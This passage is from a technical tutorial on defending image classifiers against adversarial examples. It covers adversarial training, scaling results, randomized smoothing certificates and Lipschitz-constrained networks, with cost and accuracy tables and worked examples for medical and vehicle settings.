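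The problem becomes more likely as ε grows. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) counters it by penalizing the network when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions, which discourages the curved shape in the table. Its network has 43.93% robust accuracy but only 79.84% clean accuracy. A simpler precaution is to run PGD on a few hundred held-out images after every pass through the data and, if accuracy drops, return to the last good copy of the weights. For a safety-critical model, the compute saved by single-step training is seldom worth the risk of missing such a collapse.

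### Robust overfitting and generated images

Training with many attack steps leads to a slower form of overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documented this robust overfitting and found that stopping near the peak achieves much of the improvement that later methods had claimed. The plain network with 53.42% in the TRADES comparison comes from that paper. Engineers need a separate validation set to choose when to stop, because choosing on the test set inflates the reported result.

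Another remedy is more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and engineers now add millions of artificial ones from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. RobustBench lists four networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, that show the effect:

| Year | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
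| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so some of the accuracy that early adversarially trained networks lost was due to a shortage of data. The training methods also changed between these entries, so the table does not isolate the effect of the extra data. The last row suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity, since half as many images from a better generator gave a higher score.

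The gain may be harder to obtain outside CIFAR-10. A generator of chest X-rays would have to reproduce small tumours faithfully and label each image correctly, and the CIFAR-10 results are no evidence that it can.

### The 2024 scaling study

By 2024 the leading networks had grown large and their training sets larger still, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Seven generator settings supplied images of different quality. All the networks used ten-step TRADES training with β = 5. From more than 230 training runs, they fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack, of which the simplest has the form

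loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that no amount of scale removes. Better generated images lower both B and E.

The fits showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the compute spent on it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the old network, which had 267 million weights. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, using 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

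They also predicted a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting near it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from one family of networks and one training recipe, so the ceiling applies only to that recipe, and a better algorithm could follow a different curve.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to label the attacked versions. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture had become ambiguous or now looked like a different animal or vehicle. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to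 the predicted ceiling.

The match is suggestive, but it depends on three people from the research team and on an untested assumption about 7,371 images. The invalid images matter more to anyone writing a requirement. Adversarial examples are defined on the assumption that a change within ε does not alter the true class, and at 8/255 on such small images, that assumption failed for about 7% of the test set. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

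### The record since 2024

The 73.71% network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, although the entry directly below it had a higher number. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls a network with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy the most robust on CIFAR-10. This is the 73.71% network with MeanSparse added after training. MeanSparse computes the average value of each internal feature and removes small deviations from it, in the hope that these carry more of the attacker's change than of useful information.

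The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack with its standard gradients. Removing small deviations makes those gradients unreliable, much as rounding pixel values does, so RobustBench also reports an adaptive attack. This attack combines the stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real operation in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. It reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the added operation.

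On another CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse also appeared to raise robust accuracy, from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, RobustBench lists an apparent rise from 42.66% to 44.78%, and 42.25% after the adaptive attack. The gain disappeared in all three cases, so a buyer should treat 75.28% as a result of the standard test, not as a record.

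Similar caution applies to a newer result in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026). Wang replaced the final layer of the record-holding network with one that compares an image's internal features to a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under Wang's own tests, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer contains a hard switch that obscures gradients. Wang acknowledges this and attacked the network through two smoother substitutes and with a method that needs no gradients. These precautions are reasonable, but adaptive attacks by other people have undone many similar gains. The layer also computes part of its typical examples from the whole batch of images, so an image's label may depend on which other images are in the batch, which would be awkward in a safety case.

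Progress on the leaderboard may also have slowed because fewer people submit to it. Bunzel notes that its newest network dates from 2024.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench, using published accuracies of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture for 184 of them. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with a separate column for identical architectures. ImageNet, in the last row, is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

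| Test set and allowed change | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, same or similar architecture | Loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

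On CIFAR-10, a 7.6-point loss in accuracy more than doubles the errors on unaltered images, from about five per 100 to about 12.5. If attacks are rare, those extra errors could do more harm than the attacks the training prevents.

The 17.5 for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel reports that the leading CIFAR-100 network scores 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scores 95.34%. That is exactly the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Ordinary networks in the comparison typically score about 81% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0 from exact matches is not affected by this apparent error, but it covers only ten networks.

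The averages also include many old networks. The 2024 record-holder scores 93.68%, only 1.7 points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses as the ordinary score for a closely related architecture. This gap slightly understates the loss from adversarial training, because the robust network was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images and the ordinary one was not. The best ordinary network of any design scores 99.5%, which is 5.8 points above the record-holder. This larger gap is the relevant one for a developer choosing between a robust network and the best ordinary one.

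Combining a robust network with an accurate ordinary one at inference can recover some of the lost accuracy. RobustBench lists two such systems. MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the other has 95.23% and 68.06%. Both must run two networks for each decision, which gives up one of the main advantages of adversarial training.

### Changes outside the training threat model

Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes in S. If the network withstands all of them, geometry determines which other changes it must also withstand. For example, if the label of an image with 3,072 values survives every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, it also survives every ℓ2 change of up to 0.031, because an ℓ2 change that small cannot move any single value by more than 0.031. But the usual ℓ2 benchmark is 0.5, about sixteen times as large. In the other direction, surviving every ℓ2 change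 of up to 0.5 guarantees surviving ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255.

Beyond these overlaps, robustness in one norm can exist without robustness in the other. Two linear classifiers show how. Classifier A gives a weight of 0.1 to 48 of the inputs and ignores the rest. Classifier B gives a weight of 0.01 to all 3,072. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower a score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and an ℓ2 attacker by ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that both classifiers give an image a score of 0.3 and change its label if the score falls below zero:

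| Attack | Largest fall in A's score | Largest fall in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.151: label holds | 0.964: label flips |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.301: label flips | 1.928: label flips |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.346: label flips | 0.277: label holds |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours classifiers like A, which rely on few inputs, while training against ℓ2 attacks favours those like B, which spread their weights. Classifier A also fails once the ℓ∞ radius doubles. Deep networks are more complex, and their robustness often carries over in part to another norm or radius, but the only way to find out how much is to test them there. An engineer who needs robustness in both norms can run both attacks during training and keep the worse result for each image. With ten steps per attack, this takes about 21 pairs of passes per update instead of 11.

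In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested visible changes by laying semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs. They further trained three copies of an ordinary network, ResNet50, each on a mixture in which half of the images carried a pattern. The networks became more robust to patterns of new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people who labelled patterned images from ten easy classes scored above 93% even at the highest opacity, so the pictures remained recognisable.

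The same study compared 36 image models on six kinds of visible change, including patterns, added objects and artistic styles. Attacks succeeded about 3.2 points less often for each tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points less often for each tenfold increase in model size. These attacks did not use the models' gradients, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who knows the weights. The result on colours is more useful for the vehicle camera, because it implies that a classifier trained against black and white stickers also needs tests with red, yellow and blue ones.

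## How randomized smoothing works and what it costs

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into a provably robust one by taking its majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The proof relies only on the votes, so it holds for networks of any size or design. The main drawback is computing time, because certifying one photograph typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes.

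### The smoothed classifier

Write f for the base classifier and η for the noise. The system draws the noise for each input value independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise added to a 32-by-32 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 27.7, while a typical attack in this setting has a norm of 0.5. Such an attack barely moves the noisy copies. To change the answer, the attacker has to change the classifier's votes on a large share of them.

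*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use noise in this way to certify a classifier. It applied the mathematics of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, to pixels instead of records. The resulting radii were valid but smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee.

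### The theorem and its proof

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g returns A for every change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into the matching z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

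The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known vote shares:

1. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it labels a share p_A of the original cloud as A.
2. The worst f labels as little as possible of the shifted cloud as A. It must therefore place its A labels on points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one.
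3. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side away from the shift. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.)
4. For that f, the share of A in the shifted cloud is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of δ. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). A stays ahead as long as its share is the larger, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

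In the example, a change of 0.25 could reduce A's share from 90% to 78% at worst, and a change of 0.5 could reduce it to 61%. A change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

Because such a worst case exists, no proof can guarantee a larger radius from the same vote shares. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that no change can fool, although the theorem certifies almost no radius for one of its inputs. For a two-class linear classifier, however, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

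### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues give separate procedures for predicting a class and for certifying a radius, and the two require very different amounts of computation.

Prediction needs only enough votes to show which class is ahead. The system labels n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the top two classes. It abstains if those counts could plausibly have come from flipping a fair coin, and otherwise returns the leading class. With 100 copies split between two classes and a failure probability α of 0.001, the system answers if the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. The chance of returning a class other than g(x) is at most 0.1%.

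On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of unattacked images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If the radiology reader behaved similarly, it would exceed its 10% limit on abstentions with 100 copies but not with 1,000. An attacker who cannot change g's class can still push the vote close to even, forcing abstentions that could overload the radiologists.

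Certification also has to establish how far ahead the class is:

1. The system labels about 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as its candidate, A.
2. It labels n fresh copies and counts the votes for A. The fresh sample avoids a bias, because a class chosen for leading in one sample tends to look stronger there than it really is.
3. It computes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the value of p_A at which a count at least this high would have probability α. The true p_A is above the bound with a confidence of at least 1 − α.
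4. If the bound is 0.5 or less, the system abstains. Otherwise it treats all the remaining probability as belonging to one runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(bound).

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for A, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.890, which gives a certified radius of 0.61. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64.

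The failure probability α applies to each certificate. At α = 0.001, a hospital that certifies 1,000 images a day should expect at most about one invalid certificate a day. For the vehicle camera, which produces 108,000 frames an hour, the expected number is at most 108 an hour. An invalid certificate claims too large a radius, but the label may still be correct. A stricter α reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces it from 1.91 to 1.82. All these probabilities assume properly random noise, so the defender must also protect the random number generator.

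A deployed system certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still covers the original image if the radius around the received image exceeds ε, because the original then lies inside that radius and has the same label. If certifying every input takes too much compute, a team can certify a test set before release and use the faster vote afterwards. The team then knows roughly what share of similar inputs is safe, but not which ones.

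### How many samples a radius takes

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot prove that p_A is 1. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest certifiable radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

The table applies this to σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and adds an image for which only 90% of the votes agree. The times are based on Cohen and colleagues' figure of 110 seconds per ImageNet image, for 100,000 copies and a medium-sized network on one consumer graphics card. The other two times are scaled from that figure in proportion to the number of copies.

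| Noisy copies | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 90% agree | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 | 110 s |

A million copies would take about 18 minutes and raise the limit only to 2.17. For the image with 90% agreement, the last 90,000 copies add 0.02 to the certified radius. Large samples therefore help mainly when the vote is nearly unanimous and the required radius is close to the limit.

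Fewer than ten noisy copies cannot produce a certificate at α = 0.001, even if they all receive the same label, because a fair coin lands heads nine times in a row with a probability of about 0.002. The traffic-sign classifier has time for three consecutive forward passes, so it could use smoothing only if its hardware processed many copies at once.

### The choice of noise level

The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise allows larger certificates. But noise also hides the details that distinguish one class from another. The networks of Cohen and colleagues show the exchange on ImageNet:

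| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

(Their own summary lists σ = 0.5 for a radius of 2.0. That must be a slip, because 100,000 samples cannot certify more than 1.91 at that noise level, and later papers list the 19% with a clean accuracy of 44%.)

These radii are small in absolute terms. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could turn one value from black to white or shift 1,000 values by 8/255. The stickers in the earlier example had a norm of 12.2.

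The choice of σ also limits the radius that can be certified. With 100,000 samples, smoothing with σ = 0.25 cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.95. A developer should therefore choose the smallest σ whose maximum radius exceeds the required ε with some margin, since every further increase lowers accuracy even on unattacked inputs.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it produces useful radii only if the base classifier labels noisy images consistently and correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on such images and often misclassifies them. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier on noisy copies of the training images, and Cohen and colleagues did the same, using the σ they would later use for smoothing. Other teams also train the base classifier on adversarial examples. Either way, a developer who changes σ normally has to retrain the base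 classifier.

### Denoising before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to avoid that retraining. Each noisy copy passes through a denoiser, a network that tries to recover the clean image, and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together as a single base classifier. A bad denoiser makes the votes less consistent but doesn't invalidate the certificate. The first denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

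Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise at many different levels, each with its own numbered timestep. At timestep t, the model expects an image of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. To match the noise of randomized smoothing, the system finds the timestep at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √a and runs the model. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0 and the matching timestep has a = 0.5.

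When a diffusion model generates a picture from pure noise, it removes the noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead take the model's first estimate of the clean image and stop. This is much faster, and ordinary classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting images. Carlini and colleagues argue that the noisy copy already contains all the available information about the original, so further steps add fresh noise and plausible but made-up details, which may belong to another class. *DiffSmooth* (2023) shows theoretically that, under mild conditions, the single-step estimate approximates the average of the images that a full diffusion process would generate, and that this average is close to the original.

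With no retraining, this method reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test images. Part of the gain came from a stronger classifier, trained on extra data, which scored 88.6% on clean images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with a classifier that scored 81.35%, and certified accuracy at the same radius was 61.0%.

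Denoising can also damage clean images. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, applied one-step denoising to the inputs of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. At a high noise level, the smallest version's accuracy at naming objects fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, and its score for outlining them fell from 79.3 to 61.3. In one picture the denoiser removed a boat. A small tumour could presumably disappear in the same way. At a low noise level, clean accuracy did not fall, but the strongest of three attacks left only 2.2% of the labels correct.

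Belousov and colleagues denoised a single copy of each image instead of taking a vote over many, so their figures do not measure a full smoothed classifier. Their attacks changed pixel values by up to 3/255. On images of this size, the ℓ2 norm of such a change could reach 4.6, which is beyond the certified radii usually reported. The damage to clean images is a more useful warning than the results under attack.

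### Results on ImageNet in 2025

Adding a diffusion model to remove noise increases the computation needed for each vote, because the diffusion model is often larger than the classifier. Lei and colleagues trained one network to do both jobs. The first stage trains it to produce matching internal features for versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, and the second trains it to label the noisy images. The trained network needs only one forward pass per noisy copy.

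They compared this network, rRCM, with methods that use a separate denoiser. Two of these use more computation on each noisy copy. *DensePure* (2022) denoises in several steps and votes over several results, and DiffSmooth adds a second, smaller round of noise and voting after denoising. All figures are for 500 test images on one data-centre graphics card, with α = 0.001.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Accuracy at radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
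|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rRCM | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| rRCM | 100,000 | 53 s | 76.8% | 63.0% | 45.6% | 28.0% |
| rRCM, deeper network | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| One-step diffusion (Carlini and colleagues) | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes per copy | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 69.8% | 62.2% | 36.4% | 21.6% |
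| DensePure, 5 votes per copy | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |

At a radius of 0.5, the accuracies are within four points of each other, which is about the margin of error for 500 images, but the computing times differ by a factor of more than 500. The accuracy differences are more convincing at larger radii, where the single network is the most accurate. For a hospital with 1,000 images a day, the fastest method would take about 1.7 hours of computing a day, one-step diffusion about 64 hours and DensePure about 870. Chest X-rays would need their own trained network, and the accuracy might be quite different.

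Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the separate denoiser and tried to correct for its errors. They note that the denoised image equals the original plus the denoiser's error in estimating the noise, and that this error has a larger effect as σ grows. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. Their method resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the noise instead of the image. At each training step, they adjust the noise so that the classifier is more likely to misclassify the denoised image, then train the classifier on that image.

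On ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies, this gave 74% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68% for ordinary training on denoised images and 62% for no further training. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 29%, 22% and 13%. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so the true accuracy at a radius of 0.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 82%, which is too wide a range to show whether their method beats rRCM. On handwritten digits, networks trained directly on noise did better at small radii, with 99.0% against 95.4% at a radius of 0.25.

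### Why the certificates cover so little in the ℓ∞ norm

A certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d on an image with d input values, by the geometry described earlier. The ImageNet images in these tests have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.33/255, which is less than 1/255, the smallest possible step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

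Covering the usual ImageNet benchmark of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that requires σ of at least 1.6, and that much noise greatly reduces accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one-step diffusion at similar noise levels on 250 images. The method correctly classified 62.0% of the images with a certificate of any size at σ = 1.0, 38.4% at 1.5 and 26.8% at 2.0. The paper's new method, which feeds information from the input back into each denoising step, raised the last two figures to up to 46.8% and 32.0%, but this is still far from useful certification at 4/255.

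Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other kind of noise might suit other norms. In 2020, three groups found strict limits on that hope for ℓ∞:

- Blum, Dikkala and colleagues showed that any noise that works for every base classifier must grow in proportion to ε√d at almost every pixel, so on large enough images it drowns the content.
- Kumar, Levine and colleagues studied a broad family of noise in which each value gets an independent draw. The largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and no member of the family beats Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor.
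- Yang, Duan and colleagues reached the same rate for any method that uses only the vote shares under noise.

A proof that used more information about the network could avoid these limits, but smoothing would then lose its main advantage, which is that it works with any network.

Higher resolution makes up for some of the loss. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise per pixel. Cohen and colleagues argue that the larger image can therefore tolerate about four times as much noise before its content disappears. How much a network can benefit depends on how much fine detail the task needs, since averaging preserves a traffic sign better than a faint shadow on a lung.

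### Uneven losses across classes

Smoothing can also stop a classifier from ever predicting one of its classes. Suppose the base classifier labels an input "tumour" only when a single measurement lies within 0.3 of some value, and "clear" otherwise. With σ = 0.5, it labels only 45% of the noisy copies "tumour" even when the original input is at the centre of that band. The smoothed classifier therefore labels every input "clear", and no perturbation changes that label.

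In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Mohapatra and colleagues proved that smoothing shrinks compact decision regions, which makes accuracy differ between classes, and that training on noisy images does not necessarily fix this. Average certified accuracy can hide the problem. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a tumour, a model that always answers "clear" has 98% certified accuracy at every radius. A requirement for a model that reads X-rays should therefore set a minimum certified accuracy for images with tumours as well as for the whole test set.

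### Certifying with fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation time is to sample fewer noisy copies and accept a slightly smaller certified radius. Lei and colleagues found that cutting the sample from 100,000 to 10,000 copies reduced the time from 53 to 6 seconds and lowered certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at any radius up to 2.5.

Fixing ε in advance allows much larger reductions in computation, because the system only has to show that p_A is above Φ(ε/σ), not find the largest radius for each image. This threshold is 0.841 when ε and σ are both 0.5. If all the votes agree, 40 are enough at α = 0.001. The system can test in stages, for instance with 100 copies, then 1,000 more, then 10,000 more, and stop as soon as one stage succeeds. It must divide α among the stages, because each one is another chance to certify an image wrongly. With a third of α for the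 first stage, an image passes if at least 96 of its first 100 copies agree.

If 70% of the images pass at the first stage and another 20% at the second, the average is 1,400 copies per image, about a seventh of a fixed 10,000. Horváth, Müller and colleagues reported savings of up to 55 times for predetermined radii in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which includes staged testing of this kind. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) works without a predetermined radius and uses a small first sample to predict how many copies each image needs. This made certification more than three times faster but reduced the radius by up to 0.05.

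Staged tests bring smoothing closer to the vehicle camera's time limit, but only for small radii. At about 0.6 ms per copy, the speed of the fastest network in the table, 40 copies take 24 ms, but the classifier has only 15 ms. For ε = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, 19 unanimous votes are enough and take about 11 ms. The 0.6 ms figure comes from a data-centre graphics card processing large batches, which a car is unlikely to match. When the vote is divided, the system would need more copies than the time allows and would have to abstain.

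## How Lipschitz-constrained networks work and what they cost

A Lipschitz-constrained network has a known Lipschitz constant, L, so a developer can compute a certified radius in one forward pass, without sampling. However, the constraint lowers clean accuracy, restricts the choice of layers and usually gives guarantees only in the ℓ2 norm.

### From the margin to a certified radius

Write F(x) for the list of class scores that the network gives to input x. The constraint is

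‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The radius follows in three steps:

1. To change the label, an attacker must close the margin M between the highest score and another one. If the highest score falls by a and the other rises by b, then a + b must be at least M.
2. These two changes alone give the output change a length of √(a² + b²). That length is smallest when a and b are both M/2, which makes it M/√2.
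3. A change δ to the input can move the output by at most L · ‖δ‖₂, so the attacker needs a change of at least M/(√2 · L).

The certified radius is therefore

R = M / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.40 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.283, or about 72/255. If the developer can only prove that L is at most 10, the certified radius falls to about 7/255, even if the true constant is 1, because the radius is calculated from the proven bound.

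Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues show that a large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is known. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network (one with L = 1) had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

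Randomized smoothing relies on the same principle. If p is a class's share of the vote under noise of size σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base classifier. The difference between two classes' values has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the smoothing radius.

### Why an ordinary network gets useless certificates

Most networks are chains of layers, and the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most W can stretch any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. A developer can therefore quickly calculate a valid upper bound for an ordinary network, but it is usually far too high.

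Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs still have a combined constant of 1, but the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Using that product as the bound, even a margin of 10.2 certifies a radius of only 0.000007, less than a five-hundredth of the smallest step in one 8-bit pixel value.

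*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds on the constant by treating all the layers together. But in the paper's version, computing time grows with the cube of the number of activation functions, so doubling that number makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

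Even a perfect bound on the Lipschitz constant would not show most ordinary networks to be robust, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the data. The usual solution is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 from the start, so that the product of these constants, which bounds the network's constant, is also at most 1 at any depth.

The layers should not shrink their inputs much either. If each of 20 layers shrinks the relevant direction by 10%, only 12% of the original difference between two inputs remains, which reduces the margin. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1 and which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

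### A penalty during training

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when WᵀW = I, that is, when W is orthogonal.

According to Brau and colleagues, one gradient step on this penalty, with β and the learning rate both set to ½, is the same as one step of a known method for making a matrix orthogonal. The step changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeated on its own, it takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But during training the classification loss also moves the weights at every update, and only a few correction steps are practical each time, so the matrix stays close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal.

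Small errors in each layer's Lipschitz constant compound with depth. If the largest singular value in each of 20 layers is 1.02 instead of 1, the product is 1.49. Certified radii computed with L = 1 would then be up to 49% larger than the developer can prove. The developer can fix this by computing an upper bound on each layer's constant after training and dividing the radii by the product of these bounds.

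Some penalties provide no certified guarantee. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to training images and penalize the network when its internal features change too much. On MNIST, one of their networks kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.20, while the unconstrained networks almost completely failed. Khan et al. describe this robustness as empirical and not certified, because sampling cannot rule out a steeper change between the samples.

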